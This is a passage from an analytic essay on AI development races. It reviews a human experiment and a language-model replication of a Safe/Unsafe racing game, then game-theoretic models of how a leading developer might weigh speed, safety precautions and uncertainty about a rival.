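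In the experiment, 471 people were recruited online and matched in pairs, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a technology race. In every round, the two participants simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. It earned 2.4 units if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company with the most progress won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

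A company that won or tied for first place could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser faced no such risk, and one company's setback did not harm the other. Both participants could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

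In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two participants who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that participant wins the whole prize and can expect 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both always choose Unsafe at that maximum, each can expect only 7. Luck plays no part in progress, so a tiny sacrifice of safety can turn defeat into victory, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

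Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would act more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. But participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both treatments, and the gamble they had picked in an earlier task did not predict how they raced. The researchers then added the 10% treatment, where participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

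The remaining results come from analyses not planned in advance, which cover 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a participant who had just chosen Safe, this ratio was 1.9 in a more detailed regression but only 1.3 in the preregistered one, which allows each pair its own general tendency toward Unsafe. The 1.3 estimate narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

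The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in a regression that included the participant's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that left it out. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead.

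In this game, the effect of a participant's position is hard to separate from their habit of choosing Unsafe. Everyone advances at least one step per round, and only Unsafe choices add more, so a participant who leads by one step has chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. People who like choosing Unsafe will therefore tend to be in front, which can hide any caution that leading causes.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to open with Safe and then copy. Copying might therefore be a good strategy at the higher risks, but the simulation matched the experiment best when success had little influence on which strategies spread.

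The experiment is most useful as evidence about retaliation in a race where both sides can see everything. It did not vary how predictable the rival was, so it cannot show how people respond to an unpredictable one. It also does not test whether a trailing competitor would take risks that endanger everyone, because a setback harmed only the participant who took the risk. People might be more careful when a disaster would also hurt others, or less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

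### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, but individual people varied far more than separate runs of any one model.

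Groups with similar overall rates can also respond differently to a rival. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. The 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because it chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The two copies racing each other therefore made the same choices without needing to respond to each other.

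In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than companies in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that companies that often choose Unsafe become leaders. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position when the prompt didn't describe the executive's attitude to risk, and adding a description moved that rate close to 0% or 100%.

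A model may also choose without understanding the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven models in the comparison. Language models' choices in this race are therefore poor evidence of how people who are behind would behave, though they show that instructions can matter more than competitive position.

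### Forestalling or provoking a reckless rival

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, disputes a common argument for racing, which it summarises as "if we don't build it, then they will". This argument for racing is strongest when the rival is reckless and its mistakes would harm everyone, because the leader might prevent a disaster as well as a defeat by finishing first. If the rival's mistakes would harm only the rival, the leader doesn't have this extra reason to finish sooner.

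Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year, while a reckless laggard succeeds at a rate of 0.1 and causes disasters at a rate of 0.1. The first success or disaster ends the race, so the chance of a disaster is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If the leader doubles its speed without adding any danger, the chance falls to 12.5%. If doubling its speed gives the leader's victory a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is about 16%, which is still lower than 20%.

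But the laggard may speed up in response. If it works 50% faster, and so succeeds and causes disasters 50% more often, the total chance of a disaster returns to 20% and the leader has gained no safety. If the laggard doubles its speed, that chance rises to 23%.

The human experiment somewhat supports this worry, since participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rivals did. But Unsafe was the only way to go faster, so the experiment can't show whether participants were responding to a rival's speed or to its recklessness. A leader that gains speed by hiring more researchers might provoke less corner-cutting than one that skips safety tests.

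Hurrying can also change how far behind the rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up on the prize, which lowers the risk. In the table of laggards above, with an enmity of 0.6, pushing a rival from close behind to far behind removes a 20% risk of disaster. But pushing a level rival to close behind raises its risk from 2% to 20%.

A leader unsure of its rival's position has to weigh these effects. Suppose extra speed would push the rival back one row in the table, and the rival would know it.

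| Leader's belief about the rival | Risk from the rival now | Risk if the leader hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 60% level, 20% close behind, 20% far behind | 5.2% | 12% |
| 20% level, 60% close behind, 20% far behind | 12.4% | 4% |

The same extra speed more than doubles the risk under one belief and cuts it by two-thirds under the other, even though the leader is very uncertain in both cases. The effect depends on how likely the leader thinks it is that a little extra speed would make the rival desperate, and how likely that it would make the rival give up.

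A rival that does not know its own position may not respond in either way. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a competitor may overestimate its rival and invest too much in capability, which raises the risk. A leader's display of speed could cause this if it makes a laggard think the lead is larger than it is.

### When reckless competitors win

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competitors willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 study that found 72 programmes in 37 countries researching artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Several of the actors behind these programmes dismissed safety concerns. If cutting corners makes a competitor faster, the winner will tend to be more reckless than the average competitor.

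Pham and colleagues report that winners in the human experiment chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. For the language models, the difference was about 20 points. The rules guarantee such a difference, because the participant with more Unsafe choices always makes more progress. Real races also involve luck, and the more luck there is, the less we can infer from a victory about the winner's precautions.

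Suppose a rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless. If it is careful, it trails the leader by 13 points on average. Being reckless gains it 8 points, which reduces the average gap to 5.

| Combined spread σ | Careful rival wins | Reckless rival wins | Share of the rival's victories that are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 15.9% | 97% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 30.9% | 76% |
| 20 | 25.8% | 40.1% | 61% |
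| 40 | 37.3% | 45.0% | 55% |

A trailing rival can hardly win without cutting corners when the spread of its prospects is small, but with a large spread it can be careful and still win by luck. Its victory is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness when its prospects were less predictable.

Because a reckless rival is more likely to win than a careful one, the leader should expect a rival's victory to be less safe than the average over the two types suggests. If a careful rival's victory is safe 95% of the time and a reckless rival's 50% of the time, that average is 72.5%. But once the rival has won, the chance that its victory is safe is 51% at a spread of 5, 61% at 10 and 70% at 40. A leader that has little enmity and uses the average will therefore underestimate the value of winning, especially when there is little luck. At full enmity, using the average makes no difference.

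Matching a reckless rival is still a bad response. Suppose the leader knows that its rival is reckless and 5 points behind, and the combined spread is 10. If a disaster follows 5% of the time when the leader wins and 50% of the time when the rival wins, the total chance of a disaster is 19%. If the leader drops the same precautions as the rival, it regains its 13-point lead and wins 90% of the time, but the chance of a disaster rises to 50% whoever wins.

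A small concession on safety can lower the total chance of a disaster. If the leader gains 2 points by letting its own risk rise from 5% to 7%, the total falls from 18.9% to 17.4%. A leader that cares only about avoiding a disaster should accept a risk of up to 9% for those 2 points, if the rival does not respond. With a combined spread of 40, the reckless rival is more likely to win and the total chance of a disaster is 25%, yet the same 2 points would justify raising the leader's own risk only to 6.6%.

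## What a leader can infer about a rival it cannot see

So far we have treated the combined spread as a fixed number. But the part that comes from the leader's ignorance changes during the race, because each month that passes without the rival winning is evidence about the rival.

### A rival of unknown speed

Suppose a rival succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. Its chance of success within two years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Now suppose the leader doesn't know the rate and thinks 0 and 0.4 are equally likely, perhaps because the rival's method may not work. The average rate is still 0.2, but the two-year chance of success is half of 1 − e^(−0.8), or 27.5%.

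The uncertain rival is less of a threat than one known to have the same average hazard rate, which contradicts the second premise of the argument for hurrying. Doubling the hazard rate less than doubles the chance of success by a given date, because a rival can win only once. The possibility of a high rate therefore adds less to the threat than the possibility of a zero rate removes. The same holds for any date and any mean-preserving spread of the rate.

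Speed is also worth less against a rival whose rate is unknown. If the leader is certain to finish in two years, finishing slightly earlier raises its chance of winning by 13.4 percentage points per year saved when it knows the rival's rate, and by 9.0 when it doesn't.

All this assumes that the leader knows the rival's average rate. If it instead knows the average time the rival will need, the result can reverse. A rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years. A rival equally likely to need 2.5 or 7.5 years on average has the same overall average, but its probability of succeeding within two years is 39%, which is higher than if its rate were known to be 0.2. Uncertainty around an estimate of "about five years" therefore raises the threat over the next two years, while uncertainty around "about one chance in five each year" lowers it, even though the two estimates sound the same.

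In either case, the rival's silence is reassuring. By Bayes' rule, two years without a success lower the chance that the rate is 0.4 from 50% to 31%, so the expected rate falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. At any moment, the expected rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the leader's beliefs about the rate. The variance starts at 0.04, so the expected rate at first falls by 0.04 a year. It falls faster the more uncertain the leader is, and does not fall at all if the leader is certain that the rate is 0.2.

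### Doubt that both sides share

The rival may also be learning from its own failures. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms don't know how easy the innovation is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* solves a related model exactly. In that model, a firm's research effort equals the probability it assigns to the innovation being feasible, multiplied by the effort it would make if it knew the innovation was feasible. If the silent rival cuts its effort in proportion to its fall in confidence from 50% to 31%, the leader should expect a rate of about 0.08 instead of 0.12.

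Firms learn faster when there are more competitors. If they are all trying to build the same technology and doubt that it is feasible, the chance that it is feasible falls to 31% after two silent years from one firm, 17% with two firms, and 2% with five. Malueg and Tsutsui find that extra competitors raise each firm's effort for given beliefs but also change how quickly those beliefs shift, so the overall effect on effort can go either way.

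Hearing nothing from a rival makes a firm more doubtful about the project both are pursuing, but news of a partial success reduces that doubt. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a firm will therefore have mixed feelings when a rival completes an intermediate stage. The rival has moved ahead, but it has also shown that the project may be easier than the firm feared.

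Suppose two firms each need two breakthroughs to win, and the project has an even chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, both make breakthroughs at the same rate, so each firm starts with a 25% chance of winning. When one makes the first breakthrough, both learn that the project is feasible, but the firm left behind now wins only if it makes two breakthroughs before its rival makes one more. That chance is also 25%, so learning that the project is feasible exactly offsets falling behind. If the firm had thought the project less likely to be feasible, its rival's success would have raised its estimate of its own chance of winning.

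A firm that cares about safety has less reason to be ambivalent. Both effects raised the rival's chance of winning, which went from 25% to 75%.

### Progress that accumulates out of sight

If two teams have the same constant hazard rate, one that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that started this morning. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops this assumption, which he says "troubles existing models," so that what a firm has already learned affects how it behaves.

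If knowledge accumulates, a longer silence can mean that the rival is probably closer to success. Suppose a rival must complete two steps in order, each at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the leader will see only the second. The average time to finish is again five years. After two silent years there is a 44% chance that the rival has completed the first step, and after ten years an 80% chance. The table shows the rate at which the leader should expect the rival to succeed, given that it hasn't done so yet. In the last column, there is also an even chance at the start that the rival's project is impossible.

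| Years of silence | Known rate of 0.2 | Rate of 0 or 0.4 | Two hidden steps | Two hidden steps, possibly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The last column is probably the most realistic. The danger rises for a little over three years, peaks at 0.087, and then falls as the leader begins to suspect that the rival is stuck rather than close.

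*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race in which neither firm can see the other's progress. Each firm's innovation improves by random jumps, which it keeps secret until it files a patent, and the first to file has the advantage. In equilibrium, each firm files once its innovation is worth more than a threshold that falls over time. A firm that has not filed must still be below the threshold, but the longer it has been at work, the more likely it is to be only just below, so that one more jump would end the race. Each firm therefore becomes more afraid of losing and files for less valuable innovations.

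The race ends sooner on average if the firms can see each other's progress. A firm that sees its rival near the threshold files early to forestall it, the rival anticipates this and files earlier still, and so on. Secrecy slows this down because neither firm knows whether the other is close. Suppose the threshold stands for how finished a dangerous technology must be before a firm releases it. Firms then lower that standard year by year while they hear nothing from their rivals, and they can lower it at once if they see each other's progress completely.

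*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) shows the effect on a leader most clearly. The leader needs one more breakthrough and tends to put off work, while the chaser needs two. If the organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough immediately, silence means the chaser still needs two, so the leader can safely delay. If the organiser announces only the final winner, the leader grows suspicious. It starts work earlier than it would if it knew the chaser had made no breakthrough, but later than if it knew the chaser had made one. This pattern requires a fixed deadline, which many races lack.

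### Whether silence is good or bad news

A leader should first consider how the rival could win. If the rival needs one lucky idea, a long silence makes its success less likely. If it needs a series of steps, the leader should also consider whether it would hear about the early ones. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms may conceal success in the first stage, so silence implies only that the rival has not completed the second, which is weaker evidence against it. In the two-step example, two years without any visible step would lower the chance that the project is feasible from 50% to 31% if the leader could see both steps, but only to 45% if it could see just the last.

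Spending is usually easier to see than results. Hopenhayn and Squintani observe that firms often keep results secret while their research budgets, laboratories and teams are public. As an invented example, suppose a rival that has completed its first step expands its team 80% of the time, and any other rival does so 20% of the time. After five years of silence on a project that might have been impossible, the table gives an expected rate of 0.08. The leader should raise that estimate to 0.20 if the rival is expanding and lower it to 0.02 if it is not. A leader can therefore learn more from a modest clue about spending than from years of silence.

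A rival's decision to continue is also evidence that it has found something encouraging, but two firms can mislead each other this way. In Moscarini and Squintani's *Competitive experimentation with private information* (2010), two firms each have some private information about how promising an invention is, and each sees only whether the other is still in the race. Each stays partly because the other stays. When one quits, the survivor learns how pessimistic the other had been, and may quit immediately and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. They mention the "fifth generation" computers of the 1980s, which programmes in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued at the same time and abandoned in the early 1990s. A leader that continues because its rival continues should consider whether the rival is continuing for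 the same reason.

A rival may also hold back because it has seen evidence of a problem. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) studies two players who receive separate evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. A player about to invest first has to consider that the other may have held back because of bad news it received privately, so players wait for more evidence before investing. Similarly, a leader about to deploy a dangerous technology has a reason to test again if a rival could deploy but has not.

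The leader must also allow for delays between a rival's work and its results. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study research with such delays, and mention the New Horizons probe, which launched in 2006 and passed Pluto in 2015. If a rival's results appear a year after the work that produced them, two years without results are evidence about only one year of work. In the example with a rate of 0 or 0.4, the expected rate then falls to 0.16 instead of 0.12.

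### When the better-informed firm loses

A leader often knows more than its rivals about what will work, but this can put it at a disadvantage. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) models a race between an established firm and a startup to make an innovation that may not be feasible. The firms have the same costs and abilities and compete for the same prize. Each receives a private signal about feasibility, and the established firm's signal is more accurate. Either firm can quit at any time, but it cannot return, and its rival sees it leave. In one equilibrium, the startup wins more often and earns more than the established firm. If the established firm's information is much better, this is the only equilibrium.

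This example follows their equations. The innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible, and if it is, each firm working on it succeeds at a rate of 0.4 a year. The established firm's signal is right 80% of the time and the startup's 70%. Research is worth its cost only while a firm thinks the chance of feasibility is above 25%.

1. Suppose the established firm receives a bad signal. It now puts the chance of feasibility at 20%, so research is not worthwhile on its own information.
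2. It could pay to stay in the race and learn the startup's signal from when the startup quits. But a startup with a bad signal that sees the established firm at work infers that the established firm is optimistic, and stays for about two years. By then so much joint failure has accumulated that even a good signal from the startup would leave the chance at 10%. The information would come too late, so the established firm never starts.
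3. The startup sees this and learns the established firm's signal for free. If its own signal is bad too, it gives up immediately. If its own signal is good, the two signals together imply a 37% chance of feasibility, so it carries on alone for up to 1.4 years. If the innovation is feasible, it succeeds in that time with probability 43%.
4. If the established firm's signal is good, it starts, and both firms eventually learn each other's signals. They then quit at the same time, so they have equal chances of winning.

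Overall, the established firm wins 18.3% of races and the startup wins 21.3%. The startup's advantage comes entirely from step 3. Without a rival, the established firm would succeed more often, 36.7% of the time against the startup's 33.3%.

The established firm makes no mistake here, and Awaya and Krishna prove that its profit rises with the accuracy of its signal. They also find that a firm would be worse off if it replaced its experienced researchers with new graduates so that it became the less-informed firm. The established firm is at a disadvantage because it can gain little by learning from the startup. When neither firm can see the other quit, neither can learn from the other, and the better-informed firm again earns more.

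A leader therefore shouldn't ignore what a rival knows just because the leader is right more often. In step 3, the established firm would want to do research if it knew the startup's signal, because a 37% chance is above its threshold. As Awaya and Krishna note, the startup's persistence would look like overconfidence to an outsider, but it is a correct response to both signals. If a competitor persists with an approach after seeing the leader reject it, the leader should pay attention, because the competitor has already taken the leader's doubts into account.

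However, the model does not support cutting safety. The established firm loses these races because it has abandoned the project, so working faster on its other projects would not help. Keeping a small team on the rejected approach would help, because the firm could then return cheaply if the startup persisted. The model excludes this option because it does not allow re-entry.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

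The calculations above need a prior belief, such as an even chance that the rate is 0 or 0.4. A leader may have no good basis for one. Economists call this ambiguity, and there are several rules for choosing under it. A leader can give every possibility the same weight and choose the action with the best average outcome. It can choose the action with the best worst case. Or it can minimise its maximum regret, where regret is how much worse its action turns out than the action it would have chosen had it known the truth. Manski (2023) applies the regret rule to climate policy in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*.

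A cautious leader might plan for the widest spread it thinks possible. This raises its estimate of the chance of an upset, but once the spread exceeds the gap, assuming a still wider spread lowers the value it places on each unit of speed.

The table shows how much precaution a leader gives up under each rule when it does not know the combined spread. The leader is otherwise the same as in the example of cheap and expensive precautions, with full enmity and a 10-point lead.

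| Rule | Spread may be 5, 10 or 20 | Spread may be 5, 10, 20 or 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Best worst case | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A leader that plays for the worst case considers only the widest spread on its list, because that is always the worst one. Adding a spread of 40 makes this leader more pessimistic about winning, and it gives up less precaution. Under the regret rule, the addition doesn't change the leader's choice, because that choice balances the risk of giving up too much precaution if the spread is 5 against the risk of giving up too little if it is 20. The leader then always stays within about 0.6 percentage points of its best possible chance of a safe victory.

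None of these rules leads the leader to accept a disaster risk above about 4%. Assuming the worst about the rival's average position, as Einstein did about Germany's, is much more dangerous than assuming the worst about the spread, though it may seem prudent to a leader that cannot see its rival. If the leader assumes that the rival is level with it, and the combined spread is 10, it gives up 7.1 units of precaution and accepts a disaster risk of 12.6%, compared with 3.0% at the true gap of 10.

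### Paying to find out

Information about a rival is valuable to the leader only if it might change what the leader does. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be level with the leader or 20 points behind, and luck adds a combined spread of 10. The leader has the same precautions and enmity as before.

Without further information, the leader does best to give up 4.4 units of precaution, which gives it a 79.1% chance of a safe victory. If it could learn the rival's position first, it would give up 7.1 units against a level rival and only 0.9 against a distant one. Its chance of a safe victory would then average 82.2%, a gain of 3.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to nearly two more units of lead. The leader should therefore accept a delay that shortens its lead by one unit in return for a reliable report, but not one that shortens it by three.

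Luck sharply reduces the value of learning the rival's position. If luck adds a spread of 40 instead of 10, this knowledge is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the leader would give up roughly three units of precaution either way. Learning the spread is also worth little. If the leader in the last table gives the four spreads equal weight, it would gain about 0.3 points by learning the right one. The leader should therefore investigate where the rival stands before how unpredictable it is, and put little effort into either when luck will probably decide the race.

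Old information loses value as the rival makes progress. A report that the rival was 20 points behind a year ago is not much use if one breakthrough can gain the rival 20 points. In that case the leader would do better to watch for the breakthrough than to measure the gap precisely.

Others may not share the leader's gains. In the example with a level or distant rival, learning the rival's position raises the chance that the leader causes a disaster from 4.0% to 4.9%. The leader becomes much less careful when it finds that the rival is level. This outweighs the extra care it takes when it finds that the rival is far behind, because it was not very dangerous in that case to begin with. With full enmity, the leader still prefers to know, because it wins more often. Anyone who would be harmed by a disaster and doesn't mind who wins would prefer the leader not to find out, unless a victory by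 the rival would be even more dangerous.

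## What a leader can do other than hurry

The chance of an upset, Φ(−d/σ), depends as much on the combined spread σ as on the gap d. A leader can hurry to try to widen d, or it can shrink σ by working on the same thing as its rival. It can also hedge, buy the rival, wait, or agree with the rival that both will slow down. All these alternatives to hurrying have drawbacks, and most work only against a rival the leader has already identified.

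### Copying the rival's method

Two teams that use the same method tend to succeed or fail together. Copying therefore raises ρ, the correlation between their results, which lowers σ if nothing else changes.

Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead. Its method has a standard deviation of 10, the rival's has a standard deviation of 20, and their results are independent. If the leader switches to the rival's method, its standard deviation rises to 20, and the outcome depends on how closely its results then follow the rival's. The last column shows how many points of its lead the leader could lose by switching without ending up worse off. Acceptable risk is again calculated under full enmity.

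| Leader's method | Correlation | Combined spread σ | Chance of an upset | Acceptable risk (points per unit) | Affordable loss of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0 | 22.4 | 32.7% | 2.4 | – |
| The rival's | 0 | 28.3 | 36.2% | 2.1 | none |
| The rival's | 0.5 | 20.0 | 30.9% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| The rival's | 0.8 | 12.6 | 21.5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| The rival's | 0.95 | 6.3 | 5.7% | 1.9 | 7.2 |

Copying the rival's method is worse for the leader than not copying it if the correlation between their results is below about 0.38, because the leader takes on the method's variability without sharing enough of the rival's luck. A correlation this low could easily occur in research where results depend more on the people than on the method.

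A fairly good copy makes the lead more secure but gives the leader more reason to cut corners. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of an upset falls by a third, but acceptable risk rises from 2.4 to 2.9 points because the combined spread is closer in size to the gap. Acceptable risk falls below its original level only when the copy is very close.

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, compares research to competitive sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader does best to follow the other boat's course, so that both meet the same wind. With more boats the best strategy is much less clear, since a leader cannot follow two opponents that sail in different directions. Cabral suspects the same is true of research races with more than two firms.

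### Why the laggard moves away

The laggard has the opposite interest. In Cabral's model, two firms race with no fixed end, and in each period both choose between two research paths. If they choose the same path, both move forward one step or neither does. If they choose different paths, their results are independent. Cabral's example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, where success depends on the ceramic tested, not on the laboratory testing it.

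A leader that is far enough ahead wants the gap to stay as it is, while the laggard wants it to change, for the same reasons that leaders tend to play safe and laggards tend to gamble. The leader therefore tries to choose the same path as the laggard, who tries to choose a different one. If the two paths are equally promising, each firm ends up choosing at random. If one is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the laggard, who accepts a worse path in order to differ, and the gap tends to grow.

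In a one-round version, the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 40%. The laggard starts one step behind, and a coin toss settles a tie. In equilibrium, the leader takes the better path 60% of the time and the laggard takes it 40% of the time, and the laggard catches up in 12% of races. If the leader could see the laggard's choice first, it would copy that choice and the laggard would never catch up. If the laggard could see the leader's choice first, it would catch up 20% of the time.

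So a leader that wants to copy its rival should find out what the rival is working on and keep its own choice secret. Cabral conjectures that moving second would bring a similar advantage in the longer race, but does not prove it.

The result holds only when the paths are nearly equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it, and their results move together without any effort by the leader. A leader also can't copy a dark horse it hasn't identified, because it doesn't know which path to follow.

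### Hedging with a small team

The leader can keep most of its researchers on its own method and put a small team on the rival's.

Take again the rival that normally finishes 10 units behind but has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 50. Suppose the leader gives up 2 units of progress to run a small team that has a one-in-five chance of matching the breakthrough in time. The chance of an upset falls from 10% to 8%. A little extra speed would not reduce that chance.

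Setting up the same team would be a mistake against the rival whose breakthrough is worth only 5 to 15 units. The 2 units of lost progress would raise that rival's chance of winning from 5% to 7%, and occasionally matching its breakthrough would lower that chance only to 5.6%. Hedging therefore tends to be better than speed only against rivals that would win by a lot.

A hedge is also one of the few responses that can work against an unknown outsider. A team studying an approach protects the leader against anyone who uses it, including a laboratory the leader has never heard of. But the leader has to guess the right approach, and putting a team on each of ten long shots would reduce the leader's progress by 20 units, or 2 per team.

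### Buying the rival

A leader can also try to acquire the rival or its technology. Two well-known economics papers differ on whether an established firm will usually end up with an innovation that threatens it.

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly Power* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will outbid a newcomer for a new technology. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year from its present product and would earn 12 with the new technology. If a newcomer gets the technology instead, competition lowers prices, and the monopolist earns 4 a year while the newcomer earns 5. The technology is then worth 8 a year to the monopolist (12 minus 4) and only 5 to the newcomer. The monopolist would therefore win an auction for the technology, and it may buy it even if it doesn't plan to use it.

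Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) considers an innovation that firms have not yet discovered and whose timing nobody can predict. The monopolist keeps earning its present income until some firm succeeds. In the example, its own success would add only 2 a year to the 10 it already earns, so it has less reason to hurry than the auction suggests.

To compare the two arguments, suppose the discount rate is 10% and a firm can maintain a success rate of h a year by spending 200h² a year. In equilibrium, both firms choose a success rate of 10% a year. The newcomer therefore wins half the races for a technology that the monopolist would certainly have bought at auction.

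The monopolist does worse if the new technology makes the old product worthless, so that the winner earns 12 a year and the loser nothing. Both firms would bid the same amount at an auction, but in the race the newcomer works harder because it has no current income to protect, and it wins 55% of the time.

The disagreement therefore comes from whether the technology already exists. A leader with a profitable position has a strong reason to buy a finished innovation and a weaker reason to race for an unfinished one. If its rivals are small and unpredictable, it may do better to wait and buy whichever one succeeds. This works only if there is still time to buy after a rival succeeds. If the first success decides the race, the leader must buy before it can tell which rival will succeed.

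Buying successful startups also encourages more of them to take risks. In *And the Winner Is—Acquired* (2015), Joachim Henkel, Thomas Rønde and Marcus Wagner model an established firm and many entrants that hope it will buy them. Acquisition works like the prize in a contest, so the entrants tend to choose riskier and more radical projects than the established firm does. The boldest project becomes more radical as the number of entrants grows. A leader known for buying dark horses should expect to face more of them. Some will not be for sale, because a government controls them or their owners care who wins.

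### Waiting

A competitor can also hold back. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies two firms competing for a patent, each of which can start an irreversible research project. The patent's value rises and falls at random, and once a firm starts, it makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate.

A firm with no rival should not start as soon as it expects to break even. If it waits, it can start later if the patent becomes more valuable and save its money if the patent doesn't. In Weeds's solution, the firm should start when the project's expected value reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost. If the patent's value has no upward or downward trend,

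β = ½(1 + √(1 + 8r/v²)),

where r is the interest rate and v is the volatility of the patent's value. With an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 20% a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.9 times its cost. With a volatility of 40%, it should wait until the project is worth 3.3 times its cost. Uncertainty about the prize is therefore a reason for patience, whatever uncertainty about the rival may be.

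Competition can remove this patience. If the first firm to start research were certain to get the patent, each firm would try to start just before the other, and waiting would lose all its value. Luck weakens this pressure, because a firm that starts second can still make the discovery first.

Weeds finds two possible patterns, depending on the parameters. In one, the firms start at different times, and the fear of losing makes them less patient. In the other, both wait even longer than a firm with no rival would, because each knows that if it starts, the other will soon follow and they will be in a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until somebody breaks away near the end.

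Both firms can wait like this only if each can see whether the other has started. An outsider that may already be at work in secret makes waiting riskier. Suppose such an outsider takes the patent at a rate of 10% a year, whatever the firm does. With an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 20%, a firm facing only this outsider should still wait, but only until the project is worth 1.4 times its cost, rather than the 1.9 times that would apply with no rival.

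### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

The responses so far need no cooperation. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain between two states competing to develop a powerful technology, where some discoveries along the way may harm both. The laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of research, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

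Without an outside authority to enforce the contract, the leader can't reliably pay the laggard to stay out. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses. Shared knowledge gives the leader a reason to keep its promise, because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks it.

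Stafford and Trager's model for this is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear power if they promise not to seek weapons. They report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have. They think help with civilian nuclear power was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without nuclear weapons, though they also credit military alliances. They acknowledge the worry that this help has spread weapons technology.

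A leader that shares knowledge as part of a bargain with the laggard gives up some of its lead. Suppose sharing reduces the gap from 20 points to 10 and the combined spread is 10. If the bargain holds, the laggard cannot win. If it breaks down, the chance of an upset is 15.9%, compared with 2.3% if the leader had shared nothing. A leader that cares only about winning should share only if it thinks the chance of a breakdown is below 14%. A leader that also cares about safety can accept a higher chance if the bargain lets it keep precautions it would otherwise drop.

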